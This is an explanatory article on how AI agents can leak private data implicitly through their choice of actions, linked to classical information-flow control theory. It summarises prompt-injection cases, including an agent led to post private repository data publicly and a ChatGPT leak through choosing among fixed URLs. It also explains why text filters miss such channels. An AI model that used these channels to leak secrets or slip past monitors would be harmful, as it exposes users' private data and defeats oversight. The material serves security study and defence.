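# Implicit information flows through an AI agent's choice of actions

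## How can an agent reveal a secret it never sends?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a web search, a mailbox or a calendar and reading what they return until the task is complete. Agents often need private material to be useful, and other people can see many of their actions. An implicit information flow occurs when private material affects what those people see by determining which action the agent takes, even though the agent copies none of the material into the action. The idea comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that took shape in the 1970s. Information-flow control tracks where a file's contents go after ordinary access control lets someone open it.

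### The loop and a worked example

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give a compact model of the loop in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. A controlling program sends the language model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies either with text for the user or with a request to call one tool with arguments it chooses. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the controlling program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. A secret that arrives in the second round can therefore still influence the choice of tool in the ninth. A run's trace is the sequence of its tool calls, including their arguments.

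Suppose an office worker is waiting for a blood test result. The worker asks an AI assistant to read the hospital's letter when it arrives and, if a follow-up is needed, to book it at the right clinic. The assistant should then add the appointment to the worker's work calendar, which colleagues can see. The worker's request includes the hospital's published list of what its four clinics treat: thyroid disease at Ashgrove, diabetes at Millbank, liver disease at Northgate and blood cancers at Quayside.

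When the letter arrives, the assistant books an appointment at the Quayside clinic for Tuesday at ten. The calendar entry gives the clinic's name, the day and the hour, but not the diagnosis or any figure or phrase from the letter. A colleague who sees the entry and knows what Quayside treats, or looks it up, still learns the substance of the result. The letter is the secret source, the calendar is the visible destination, and the colleague is the observer, someone who sees some of the agent's actions and has no right to the secret.

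### Labels

Information-flow control starts by giving each piece of data a label that records who may read it. (A second kind of label records how far the data is trusted.) The framework goes back to 1976, when Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* defined a relation that fixes which labels may flow into which, and an operator that gives the label of anything computed from two labelled inputs. In one example, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Medical data may flow only into places labelled medical, and a mixture of medical and financial data only into places labelled both medical and financial.

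Agent systems often use lists of permitted readers instead. Tags of Denning's kind accumulate as data mixes, while reader lists shrink. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the readers of two documents, anything derived from both has the readers *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂. An agent may send data with readers *S* to a channel with readers *R* only if everyone in *R* is also in *S*. Microsoft's developer guide *Information-flow control* gives an example in which a user called Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its draft reply has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the system won't let the agent send it to Marco on its own.

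The hospital letter's label names one permitted reader, the worker. If the assistant pasted a line from the letter into the calendar, the line would keep that label, and the check would block the entry because colleagues aren't permitted readers. But the words "Quayside Clinic" come from a public list, so a system that labels data by where it was copied from lets them through.

A cruder scheme does catch the entry. The controlling program can keep a context label, which combines the labels of everything the model has read so far, and attach it to each call the model requests. Once the model has read the letter, every call carries {worker}, so the check blocks any calendar entry, even one for a staff lunch. The scheme also misses a leak. If the letter is reassuring and the assistant books nothing, there is no call to check, but the empty calendar is still informative to anyone who knew that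 a result was due.

### Explicit and implicit flow

An explicit flow copies a secret, or something computed from it, into what the observer sees. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) deals with flows of this kind: protected values that a model copies into the arguments of a call while it puts together an otherwise harmless product offer. An implicit flow leaves the secret where it is and uses it to decide what happens. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, illustrate it with a program of two statements, in which *x* is secret and can be 0 or 1:

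*y* := 1; if *x* = 0 then *y* := 0

If *x* is 0, the program sets *y* to 1 and then to 0. If *x* is 1, the program sets *y* to 1 and skips the second assignment. Either way *y* ends up equal to *x*, though no statement copies *x*. When *x* is 1, *y* reveals it because an assignment did not run. Denning's earlier paper already covered this case by defining an implicit flow as one that results from executing *or not executing* a statement whose execution depends on a condition.

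The assistant's task has the same structure when written as a program: if the result points to blood cancer, then calendar := "Quayside Clinic". Information flows explicitly from the public list to the calendar, which is harmless, and implicitly from the letter to the calendar. The classical remedy is to label the condition as well as the data (a program-counter label). The classical standard, noninterference, requires that changing only the secrets change nothing the observer sees. The assistant fails this standard because a different letter produces a different calendar.

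Many agent systems do not try to stop all implicit flows. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their label tracking restricts direct flows, but that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may still infer a limited amount of information from the agent's decisions.

### Four ways for an action to carry the result

The choice of clinic is one channel of four, and small changes to the task bring out the rest.

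- **Whether the agent acts.** The worker uses a single general clinic, and the assistant books it only if something is wrong. An entry means bad news and no entry means good news.
- **Which tool it calls.** For a minor finding the assistant uses the calendar tool, and for a serious one it uses the staff leave tool. Both produce the same word, "Appointment", but in different places.
- **How often it acts.** A minor finding needs one visit and a serious one needs a course of six. The six entries are identical to the one.
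- **Which harmless argument it picks.** This is the original case, with four public names and a private reason for choosing between them.

Some of these channels are much easier to read than others. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured several of them on agents that browse the web. A test page offered four references, exactly one of which matched what the agent was privately looking for, and the researchers tried to identify it from the requests that reached their server. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the trials that produced a readable signal, the researchers were right 93.8% of the time using which link the agent opened, and 89.6% using whether a request came at all, which took two requests instead of one. The number of requests and their order were less reliable, at 73.5% and 67.9%, because agents plan differently from run to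 run and software sometimes merges repeated requests. The tests used one research question and pages built to be legible, so the ranking is more likely to carry over to other settings than the percentages are.

Liang and colleagues did not test the choice of tool on its own, but Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) come close in *Ghost Tool Calls*. They study agents that make likely future calls early to save time, and they asked a second model to infer the user's sensitive topic from what the tool providers received. In a small trial of nine tasks, the model inferred the topic in all nine from the full record and in three from the tool names alone. The tools were generic, such as web search and calendar lookup, which every kind of task uses. A tool with a narrow purpose, like the leave tool above, would presumably reveal more.

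A filter that checks the text of each call can't detect any of this, even if it has the whole letter and searches every outgoing call for the diagnosis, the test values and any sentence that resembles the original. It passes "Quayside Clinic, Tuesday, 10:00", and it passes each of the six entries that read "Appointment". When the assistant makes no booking, the filter has no text to check.

In two experiments, filtering tool calls did not clearly reduce leaks. When Liang and colleagues filtered the inputs and outputs of the agents' tools, their accuracy in reconstructing users' questions went from 0.89 to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mohammadi and colleagues tried a filter that strips personal details from free text before the agent sends a call. The second model then named the sensitive topic in 21% of runs, against 26% without the filter, a gap within sampling error. But much of that leak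 came from search terms that stated the topic outright, which a filter for personal details does not look for, so the result is stronger evidence about weak filters than about implicit flows.

### Honest leaks and induced leaks

In the clinic example nobody attacks anyone. The assistant does what the worker asked, does it well, and the leak is a by-product of the right answer. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, study this situation on live shopping sites. Their observer is passive: a site operator or an analytics script that records clicks, scrolling and page views, but cannot see the user's request or the agent's reasoning and does not alter the pages. They imagine a recently divorced user with diabetes who wants glucose test strips. One agent types the divorce into the search box. Another types only "glucose test strips" and then clicks on a filter for divorce party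 supplies. A monitor that watches typed text would flag the first agent and miss the second. (Roh and colleagues call such a click "explicit", because the filter's label names the fact. In the sense used here it is an implicit flow, since the site wrote the label and the user's secret only decided the click.)

The other case involves an attacker and usually begins with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Most familiar injections are designed to cause explicit flows. Microsoft's guide describes a stranger who opened an issue in a public code repository asking for information from a private one, which the agent then posted as a public comment. An injection can also create an implicit flow by making a visible, innocent-looking action depend on a private fact.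 ChatGPT leaked data this way, through its choice among fixed web addresses, after OpenAI had barred it from altering addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* from January 2026.

The distinction changes what the observer has to know and what a defender can look for. A colleague reading the calendar must find out independently what Quayside treats, whereas an attacker who induces the leak decides in advance what each action will mean. But an induced leak leaves hostile text somewhere in the conversation, and a defender may spot it or may forbid untrusted text from influencing important tool calls. Neither measure helps the office worker, because the hospital letter is genuine and the assistant is following instructions.

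### What counts as visible

Mohammadi and colleagues divide what a call discloses into three parts: arguments, destination and metadata. The arguments are the call's contents. The destination is the service or collection that receives it, and even an empty query to an oncology archive is revealing. The metadata is the tool's name, the call's size, timing and place in the order, and the number of retries. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, also count selective edits to a shared document as disclosure.

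An agent can reveal a secret just by making a call. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that opening a web page also sends the site the requested address, which sites commonly log. A call can also lead to requests to outside sites even when its destination seems private. Willison (2026) discusses a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send email to its own user's inbox without approval. The messages could contain external images, and opening a message made the user's computer request those images from outside sites.

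Whether a channel exists therefore depends on what the observer can see. If colleagues see only "busy" and "free" in the calendar, the clinic's name is hidden and that channel closes, but they can still count the appointments. The hospital's booking system receives the clinic's name and the patient's identity. The company's network staff may see only that a machine contacted the hospital.

On one set of 30 tasks, Mohammadi and colleagues found that a model given the tool providers' view named the sensitive topic 26% of the time. A model given the agent's own internal logs did so 24% of the time, even though the logs held shortened arguments. A model given only network addresses, message sizes and timing got 4%, barely above chance. Encrypted traffic can still reveal sensitive information, however. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues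 (2025) used encrypted traffic between users and specialised agents to identify which agent was in use, and from that the user's likely occupation. For example, someone who consults a diagnosis agent is probably a doctor. The two findings are compatible because the first study's tasks did not involve network addresses that gave away a topic, whereas in the second study the choice of agent suggested the user's occupation.

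## How does classical information-flow control define and stop implicit flows?

A channel exists only if the observer can see it, so the classical definition calls a program secure if secrets cannot change what the observer sees. Researchers developed this definition, and ways to enforce it, for ordinary programs between the early 1970s and about 2010.

### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, modelled a computer as a machine that several users operate by giving commands. Each user has a view of the machine, such as the contents of a screen. Take any sequence of commands *w*, and delete every command in it that came from a group of users *G*. If another user *u* has the same view after the shortened sequence as after the full one, whatever *w* was, then *G* does not interfere with *u*:

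view of *u* after *w* = view of *u* after (*w* without *G*'s commands), for every *w*

In one of their examples, the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting a certain file do not interfere with *u*. If the file did not exist at the start, the machine's output to *u* must always show the file as nonexistent, even after someone else has created it. So the definition covers whether a command was run as well as what data it wrote.

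For programs it is more convenient to vary secret inputs than to delete secret commands. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research, divide a program's variables into "high" ones, which are secret, and "low" ones, which are public. Let *s* stand for the values of all the variables at the start, low(*s*) for the public values among them, and *C*(*s*) for what happens when program *C* runs from *s*. The program has the property of noninterference if

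for all *s*₁ and *s*₂: if low(*s*₁) = low(*s*₂), then *C*(*s*₁) ≈ *C*(*s*₂)

The sign ≈ means that the observer cannot tell the two outcomes apart. Whoever applies the definition has to decide what the observer can observe. Sabelfeld and Myers note that for a smart card this should include power consumption, because the card draws its power from a terminal that the card's owner may have no reason to trust.

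The assistant that books clinic appointments fails this test, since changing only the hospital's letter changes the calendar. (It would pass a weaker test, explicit secrecy, which forbids copying a secret but allows implicit flows.)

Any visible difference violates this standard, even if no colleague knows what Quayside treats, and even if the difference reveals only one bit rather than the whole letter. The definition also makes no exception for disclosures the user wants. An assistant that puts the right clinic in a visible calendar cannot satisfy noninterference, so a classical system has to permit the entry separately through declassification, an explicit step that lowers a label.

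### Why one run cannot show a violation

Two assistants could each read the letter and then book Quayside for Tuesday, one because it matches the diagnosis to a clinic and the other because it books Quayside for everybody. Their traces would be identical, but only the first assistant leaks. The difference is what each would have done with another letter, which neither trace records. Sabelfeld and Myers make the general point that confidentiality is a property of the set of all possible runs, not of any single run.

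Many security rules are easier to check than noninterference. "Never send this file to Marco" is a safety property, meaning that a single bad trace proves a violation, and a monitor can halt the run just before the email goes out. Noninterference is not a safety property, as Russo and Sabelfeld point out in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*. A monitor that follows one run can therefore guarantee noninterference only by enforcing a stricter rule, so it will sometimes stop a program that leaks nothing.

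Examining the program's text instead of its runs does not give an exact answer either. Denning and Denning considered the statement "if *f*(*x*) halts then *y* := 0". A procedure that could always tell whether information flows from *x* to *y* could also tell whether an arbitrary computation ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve. Every method in the rest of this section is therefore an approximation, and the useful ones err by rejecting harmless programs.

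### Control dependence and the program-counter label

A step is control-dependent on a condition if the condition decides whether the step runs. In the program

if *h* then *x* := 1
*w* := 2

the assignment to *x* depends on *h*. The assignment to *w* does not, because the program reaches it either way.

A computer's program counter records which instruction comes next. The idea that it needs a label of its own comes from Fenton (1974), in *Memoryless Subsystems*, and related work on an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine. As Denning describes the machine, it saves the current program-counter label whenever it enters a conditional, and then combines that label with the label of the condition. On leaving the conditional it restores the saved label. Inside nested conditionals the label therefore reflects every condition that led to the current step. Before the machine stores a value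 computed from *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in a variable *b*, it checks that

label(*a*₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(*a*ₙ) ⊕ *pc* → label(*b*)

where *pc* is the program-counter label, ⊕ combines labels and → means "may flow to". The number 1 is public, so without *pc* the assignment *x* := 1 would always pass. Inside a branch on a secret *h*, *pc* is secret and the check fails for any public *x*.

When the check fails, Fenton's machine skips the assignment and carries on. Suppose *x* starts at 0 and the program contains "if *h* then *x* := 1". The machine skips the assignment if *h* is true, and the program never reaches it if *h* is false, so *x* stays 0 either way. Fenton proved that checking only the assignments a run reaches is enough to stop implicit flows, as long as every variable keeps the same label throughout.

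Sabelfeld and Myers describe a less precise scheme from early military systems, in which the label of a process can rise but never fall. Once such a process has tested a secret, everything it does afterwards counts as secret. Labels rise until they are too restrictive for most purposes, a problem known as label creep. An agent's context label has the same weakness, which is why it blocked the entry for a staff lunch. Labelling something secret when it does not depend on the secret, as happened here, is called over-tainting. Restoring the program-counter label after a conditional avoids some over-tainting, and is justified because reaching the next statement normally reveals nothing about which branch ran.

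### The typing rule for a conditional

A compiler can make the same check before the program runs, and it can check both branches. In Denning and Denning's procedure, the compiler finds the variables that either branch of each conditional might change, takes the greatest lower bound of their labels (with two labels, the lower one), and checks that information from the condition may flow to that level.

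The main example is a loop that runs 100 times. Each time, it reads a public flag from one file and a secret number from another. If the flag is set, the program adds one to a public count and adds the number to a secret total. The compiler accepts this, since a public flag may affect both variables. If the flag were secret, the count would reveal how many flags were set, so the compiler would reject the program.

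Volpano, Smith and Irvine (1996), in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, recast the procedure as a type system. Ordinary type systems stop a program from, say, adding a number to a word. Theirs gives types to two kinds of program fragment:

- An expression *e* has type τ if it reads only variables whose label is τ or lower.
- A command *c* has type τ *cmd* if it assigns only to variables whose label is τ or higher.

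The rule for a conditional is

```
γ ⊢ e : τ      γ ⊢ c₁ : τ cmd      γ ⊢ c₂ : τ cmd
--------------------------------------------------
        γ ⊢ if e then c₁ else c₂ : τ cmd
```

The statement below the line follows if everything above it holds, and γ lists the variables' labels. The condition and both branches must fit a single level τ. To make them fit, the system can treat a public expression as secret, which is the cautious direction. It can also treat a command of type *H cmd* (*H* for high), which writes only to secret variables, as having type *L cmd* (*L* for low), because that type guarantees less. It can't make either change in reverse.

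The compiler rejects "if *h* then *x* := 1 else *x* := 0" when *h* is secret and *x* is public. The condition has type *H*, which cannot be lowered to *L*. Each branch writes to a public variable, so it has type *L cmd*, which cannot be raised to *H cmd*. No τ therefore fits all three parts. If *x* is secret, both branches have type *H cmd* and τ = *H* works. The whole conditional then also has type *H cmd*, so a programmer can safely place it inside another conditional that tests a secret.

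Volpano and colleagues proved that every program their rules accept satisfies noninterference, a link that earlier work had supported only informally. If two runs of such a program start with the same public values, they also end with the same public values, provided both finish. Both runs take the same branch at a public condition because it reads only public variables. They may take different branches at a secret condition, but neither branch can change a public variable.

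The rule also rejects programs that leak nothing. "If *h* then *x* := 1 else *x* := 1" sets *x* to 1 whatever *h* is, but it has the same types as the leaking version. Denning and Denning gave another case: "if *x* = 0 then if *x* ≠ 0 then *y* := *z*". The inner assignment can never run, yet their procedure counts it as a flow from *z* to *y*.

Besides conditionals, a program can leak a secret through its choice of where to write. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* (Smith, 2007) gives the example of a row of numbered cells that all hold 0. The program writes a 1 into the cell whose number is the secret, then searches for the 1 and copies that cell's number into a public variable. The value written is a constant, and only its position reveals the secret, much as the choice among four public clinic names reveals the diagnosis. A sound rule has to count the cell number as part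 of what the program writes.

### The branch that does not run

Fixed labels are inconvenient. A programmer may want to keep a public value in a variable now and a secret one later. A natural solution at run time is to let the label change with the contents: on each assignment, the variable takes the label of its new value combined with the program-counter label. This seems at least as careful as Fenton's check, but it breaks Fenton's guarantee, and Fenton found the counterexample. Here is a version of it, in which *h* is secret:

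*y* := false; *z* := false
if *h* then *y* := true
if not *y* then *z* := true
output *z*

| Step | If *h* is true | If *h* is false |
|---|---|---|
| *y* := false; *z* := false | both false, both public | both false, both public |
| if *h* then *y* := true | assignment runs under a secret condition: *y* is true, secret | assignment does not run: *y* stays false, public |
| if not *y* then *z* := true | assignment does not run: *z* stays false, public | assignment runs under a public condition: *z* is true, public |
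| output *z* | false, public | true, public |

In both runs *z* equals not-*h* but has a public label, even though the monitor applies its rule correctly. When *h* is false, *y* stays false because of the secret, so *y* should be labeled secret. But the monitor updates labels only on assignment, and the assignment to *y* does not run, so the label does not change. When *h* is true, *y* gets the right label, but the second assignment does not run, so the label never reaches *z*.

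Forbidding the program-counter label to fall would catch this program but cause label creep. Denning showed that even this rule fails if the program is split between two processes. The first process tests *h* and sets *y*, and the second tests *y* and sets *z*. The second process starts with a fresh program-counter label and, when *h* is false, reads a *y* that appears public.

The mistake is easy to repeat. Russo and Sabelfeld found a similar one in a published account of how labels should move through a program. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) find the same gap in a current agent system and trace the example back to Fenton.

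### Checking both branches

One fix is to analyze the whole program, including the branch that does not run. Because *y* might have changed under a secret condition, the analysis labels *y* secret after the first conditional, whatever the value of *h*. The second condition then depends on a secret, so *z* becomes secret too, and the analysis rejects the public output.

Russo and Sabelfeld use an analysis of this kind, developed by Hunt and Sands, which is "flow-sensitive": a variable's label can differ from one line to the next. It accepts the following program, for example, which a fixed-label analysis rejects:

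*secret* := 0; if *secret* then *public* := 1

By the time the program tests *secret*, the variable holds only a constant.

Denning had already proposed combining the two approaches. Before the run, a compiler finds which variables each conditional might change and adds instructions that raise their labels when the conditional ends. In the example, both *y* and *z* become secret in both runs. Fenton, and also Gat and Saal, suggested undoing the changes instead. If a variable's label rises inside a conditional, the machine restores its old value and label when the conditional ends. Then *y* returns to false even when *h* is true, and *z* ends up true in both runs. This stops the leak, but the program no longer produces its intended result.

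### Stopping the run

Analysing both branches requires the program's code in advance and some way to reason about it. That is difficult for JavaScript, because a web page may mix code from several sources and a variable's type can change as the program runs. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, tried to catch implicit flows with run-time checks alone. The rule they used, known as no-sensitive-upgrade, stops the program if it is about to change a public variable while the program-counter label is secret.

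In Fenton's example, the run with *h* true now stops at *y* := true, before it outputs anything. The run with *h* false continues and outputs true. The rule works because no run can continue with *y* labelled secret when another run, with a different *h*, would leave *y* public.

But the rule stops the run even if the program never uses *y* again. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2010) proposed permissive upgrade, which allows the assignment and marks the variable *P*, for "partially leaked". This means the variable holds secret information in this run but might carry a public label in another. *P* is more restrictive than an ordinary secret label. A program may branch on a secret, but the run stops if the program branches on *P* data or uses it to choose which function to call. In Fenton's example, the run with *h* true gets past *y* := true and stops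 at "if not *y*".

A programmer can prevent that stop by adding an instruction just before the test that labels *y* secret in every run, so that the test always counts as secret. Austin and Flanagan also describe software that adds the missing instruction automatically. During a trial period, it does this wherever a run would have stopped and lets the run continue, without any security guarantee. In Fenton's example, the extra instruction only postpones the problem. When *h* is false, *z* now changes under a secret condition and gets the mark *P*, so the program still cannot output it as public, which is correct because the program does leak.

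The methods make different mistakes on programs that do not leak. In this table *h* is secret, everything else starts out public, and "skip" means "do nothing".

| Harmless program | Flow-sensitive analysis | No-sensitive-upgrade | Permissive upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y* := false; if *h* then *y* := true; output true | accepts | stops if *h* is true | finishes |
| *y* := false; *z* := false; if *h* then *y* := true; if not *y* then skip; output *z* | accepts | stops if *h* is true | stops if *h* is true |
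| *x* := 0; if *h* then (if not *h* then *x* := 1); output *x* | rejects | finishes | finishes |
| *x* := 0; if *h* then *x* := 1 else *x* := 1; output *x* | rejects | always stops | refuses the output |

The run-time rules do better on the third program, because its only suspicious assignment never happens. The analysis does better on the second, and a cleverer run-time rule would not change that. Russo and Sabelfeld proved that no sound, purely dynamic monitor can accept every program that the flow-sensitive analysis accepts. They call a monitor purely dynamic if its decisions depend neither on code further ahead nor on code in branches the run does not take.

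Fenton's example shows why. If its first conditional is changed to "if *h* then skip", the program always outputs true, which is harmless, and the analysis accepts it. A monitor that matches the analysis must therefore let it output true when *h* is false. The changed branch is not taken in that run, so the monitor must also let the original program output true. If instead only the second conditional is changed, to "if not *y* then skip", the result is the second program in the table. It always outputs false, and the analysis accepts it too. When *h* is true, the changed branch is again not taken, so the monitor must let the original program output false. The monitor therefore allows both outputs of the original program, which together reveal *h*.

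This limit applies only when labels can change. For fixed labels, Russo and Sabelfeld cite their earlier result that a simple monitor accepts more than the corresponding analysis and gives the same guarantee. For changing labels, they recommend a hybrid, which follows the actual run but also analyses the branches that run does not take. They proved that such hybrids can be sound and still accept more programs than the flow-sensitive analysis alone. The drawback is that the monitor needs the code of the untaken branch.

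### Runs that do not finish

Under no-sensitive-upgrade, Fenton's example outputs true when *h* is false and nothing when *h* is true. An observer who sees no output can learn *h*, so the program still violates noninterference in its full form. The typing rules leave a similar gap because they accept "while *h* do *k* := 0", where *k* is also secret, even though the loop runs forever if *h* is true.

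What the theorems about these methods actually establish is termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares only runs that finish:

for all *s*₁ and *s*₂: if low(*s*₁) = low(*s*₂), and *C* finishes from both, then low(*C*(*s*₁)) = low(*C*(*s*₂))

Here *C*(*s*) stands for the final values of the variables. A run that a monitor stops counts as unfinished. Sabelfeld and Myers obtain the same property from their general formula by letting ≈ hold whenever at least one run fails to finish. According to Austin and Flanagan, the resulting leak is one bit, or somewhat more if the program produces output while it runs.

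This definition is too weak for programs that produce output as they run, such as one that posts messages. Read literally, it counts a program as secure even if the program publishes every secret it holds and then loops forever, because there are no finished runs to compare. Russo and Sabelfeld prove their hybrid monitors secure under a stricter version, which compares the outputs that the two runs produce as they go and ignores only leaks that come from one run getting further than the other.

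## Why do many practical trackers ignore implicit flows?

Sound methods for stopping implicit flows need a label on every condition, and some also need the code of branches that do not run. Many tools in everyday use avoid both requirements by using taint tracking, which labels data and ignores conditions.

A taint tracker marks data from a chosen source as tainted, along with anything the program copies or computes from that data. If tainted data reaches a forbidden destination, the tracker raises an alarm or stops the program. TaintDroid, a monitor for Android phones, can mark the phone's location this way and detect an app that sends it to a third party. The programming language Perl has built-in taint tracking.

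In 2016, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, reduced a tracker of this kind to two rules:

- After an assignment *x* := *e*, the variable *x* is tainted if *e* mentions a tainted variable, and clean otherwise.
- Before the program outputs *e*, the tracker stops the run if *e* mentions a tainted variable.

A tracker that ignores implicit flows does nothing at a conditional. Suppose *h* is secret and the program is "if *h* then *x* := 1 else *x* := 0; output *x*". Both branches store a constant, so the tracker doesn't mark *x* as secret, even though the output reveals *h*.

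### Why tool builders accept the gap

Schoepe and colleagues say that ignoring conditions makes trackers unsound, but that the gain in practicality makes up for this. Such a tracker needs only the steps the program takes, so it avoids the difficult analysis of skipped branches.

*Taint Analysis via Heap-Aware Propagation* (Su, Navas and Gurfinkel, 2026) calls false alarms a main challenge even for a tracker that follows only explicit flows. In its example, a C program stores a block's serial number in the same record as user-supplied data. An analysis that can't tell the record's fields apart marks the serial number as user data and reports a leak when the program logs it. Tracking conditions as well would spread the marks to more data. The paper leaves implicit flows to future work and describes explicit flows as the standard scope for this kind of tool.

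Users also want some implicit flows. For example, a login page has to reveal whether the password was right. Schoepe and colleagues discuss a program that logs each request and then shows the user either some private data or "access denied". The program fails their definition if it logs the whole request, because the request contains the password. It passes if the programmer removes the password and declares the rest an intended release, even though the final message still depends on the password. Under noninterference, the programmer would also have to declassify the login result.

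### Explicit secrecy

A tracker that ignores conditions can't guarantee noninterference, so researchers needed another definition of what it does guarantee. In 1999, Volpano proposed one called weak secrecy. Any run, stopped at any point, gives a list of the assignments and outputs performed so far, leaving out the tests. A program satisfies weak secrecy if every such list, treated as a program itself, satisfies noninterference.

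Schoepe and colleagues wanted a definition that would also work for machine code. There a program can read its own instructions as data, so leaving a test out of the list may change the result. They therefore replaced the list with a function. Let *p* be any path that a program *C* can take, whether complete or partial. Let *f*ₚ(*s*) be the outcome of carrying out the steps of *p* starting from the values *s*, even if *C* itself would take a different path from *s*. The program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every such *p*,

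for all *s*₁ and *s*₂: if low(*s*₁) = low(*s*₂), then *f*ₚ(*s*₁) ≈ *f*ₚ(*s*₂)

This is the formula for noninterference with *f*ₚ in place of *C*. Schoepe and colleagues proved that explicit secrecy and weak secrecy accept the same programs in a simple language of assignments, conditionals, loops and outputs.

The assistant that books clinic appointments shows how the two formulas come apart. Written as a program that tests the diagnosis, it has one path for each of the four clinics and another for making no booking. The visible step on the Quayside path is

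calendar := "Quayside Clinic, Tuesday, 10:00"

Suppose two starting points differ only in the hospital's letter, which reports a blood cancer in *s*₁ and thyroid disease in *s*₂. The Quayside path writes the same entry from both, so *f*ₚ(*s*₁) ≈ *f*ₚ(*s*₂). Each of the other paths also has a fixed visible result. The assistant therefore satisfies explicit secrecy.

Noninterference compares what the assistant would actually do from each state. The assistant still violates it, because it would book Quayside from *s*₁ and Ashgrove from *s*₂. Explicit secrecy holds the path fixed, so its comparison uses an imaginary run in which a thyroid patient goes to the blood-cancer clinic, and the choice of path never counts as a leak. If the assistant pasted a line of the letter into the calendar, the same path would produce different entries from *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the assistant would fail both tests.

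The verdict can also change when a programmer rewrites the code without changing what it does. Suppose the assistant looks the clinic up in a table, with the diagnosis as the key:

calendar := clinic_for[diagnosis]

The program now follows the same path for all four clinics, and the function computed along that path takes the diagnosis as input. The program therefore violates explicit secrecy, although colleagues see the same calendar as before. Practical trackers handle such lookups differently. The machine-code tracker that Schoepe and colleagues prove sound taints any value fetched using a tainted address. The C tracker of Su and colleagues ignores the position within an array, so a secret index does not taint the element fetched.

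Schoepe and colleagues let whoever applies the definition decide which parts of a system count as data and which as control. Every program satisfies it if everything counts as control, while the definition becomes a form of noninterference if everything counts as data.

Nor is explicit secrecy simply a looser version of noninterference. Some programs satisfy noninterference and fail explicit secrecy, as the last row of this table shows (*h* is secret):

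| Program | Explicit secrecy | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| output *h* | violates | violates |
| if *h* = 0 then output 1 else output 2 | satisfies | violates |
| if *h* = 0 then output *h* else output 0 | violates | satisfies |

The last program always outputs 0. But the function for its first path outputs whatever *h* contains, so a tracker stops the run when *h* is 0.

Schoepe and colleagues proved that if their tracker never stops a program that runs from a given starting point, the program satisfies explicit secrecy from that point. A monitor can enforce this by watching a single run because the run contains every step of the path in question. Noninterference also depends on what would have happened on other paths, and a purely dynamic monitor lacks that information.

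### How much do trackers miss?

In 2008, King, Hicks and colleagues, in *Implicit Flows*, measured what a stricter tool would add. They ran JLift, a Java analysis that follows both explicit and implicit flows, on three login methods for SSH (a system for remote access to computers) and three cryptographic functions. They labelled passwords and keys secret and output channels public. They checked each alarm by hand and counted it as false unless they could confirm that the program could take the path that triggered it.

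JLift raised 887 alarms, of which 162 were real. Implicit flows accounted for 145 of these, or 89%. The three login methods had no explicit leaks, so a taint tracker would have found nothing there. But all 725 false alarms also came from implicit flows.

Most of the false alarms had a single cause. In Java, an operation can fail with an "unchecked exception", for example when a program uses an object that does not exist or asks for an array of negative size. If the failure happens after a secret test, the crash can reveal which branch the program took. JLift often could not prove that such a failure was impossible, so it raised an alarm. Separating out these cases changes the picture considerably:

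| Source of alarm | Alarms | Real | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit flow through an unchecked exception | 757 | 51 | 706 |
| Any other implicit flow | 113 | 94 | 19 |

When unchecked exceptions were excluded, only 17% of the implicit-flow alarms were false. The false alarms that discouraged tool builders therefore came largely from this one feature of Java and a weak analysis of it. King and colleagues recommended better checks for exceptions that cannot occur, and reports that list explicit flows first and exception flows last.

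A "real" alarm in this study means only that the program can take the path, not that the leak is harmful. Login software, for example, is supposed to reveal whether a login succeeded. King and colleagues chose security code because they expected it to contain many implicit flows, so the 89% would probably be lower for ordinary software.

For *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript*, Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) collected 56 programs with known security problems and examined which kinds of tracking would detect each problem. Forty-six ran on servers and had flaws such as letting outsiders inject code. The other ten ran in web browsers and collected information about the visitor, such as which fonts or browser extensions were installed.

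Taint tracking detected every problem in the 46 server programs. In the browser scripts, private information leaked through implicit flows. Browsers show visited links in a different colour, so one script checked a link's colour and used the result to control a request for an image. To catch such scripts, a tracker has to mark whatever a program writes under a secret condition. No problem in the collection required tracking the other kind of implicit flow, in which the absence of a write reveals something.

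Tracking implicit flows added substantial overhead in some programs. The share of assignments that wrote sensitive values was on average 45% lower with taint tracking alone than when the tool also followed writes under secret conditions. Following those writes raised the average number of tracked operations from 5,919 to 19,555 in the browser scripts, but by less than 0.1% in the code-injection programs. In five server programs, the stricter tracking flagged additional flows to forbidden destinations, but inspection showed that all of them were false alarms.

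For confidentiality, these results favour taint tracking less than the 46 successes suggest. In most of the server programs, the problem was untrusted input reaching a sensitive operation. Only 17 of the 56 programs had confidentiality problems. Seven were server programs that exposed leftover memory contents, which taint tracking caught, and the other ten were the browser scripts. Staicu and colleagues do not present their collection as representative, and a collection of known problems can't show how many leaks nobody has noticed.

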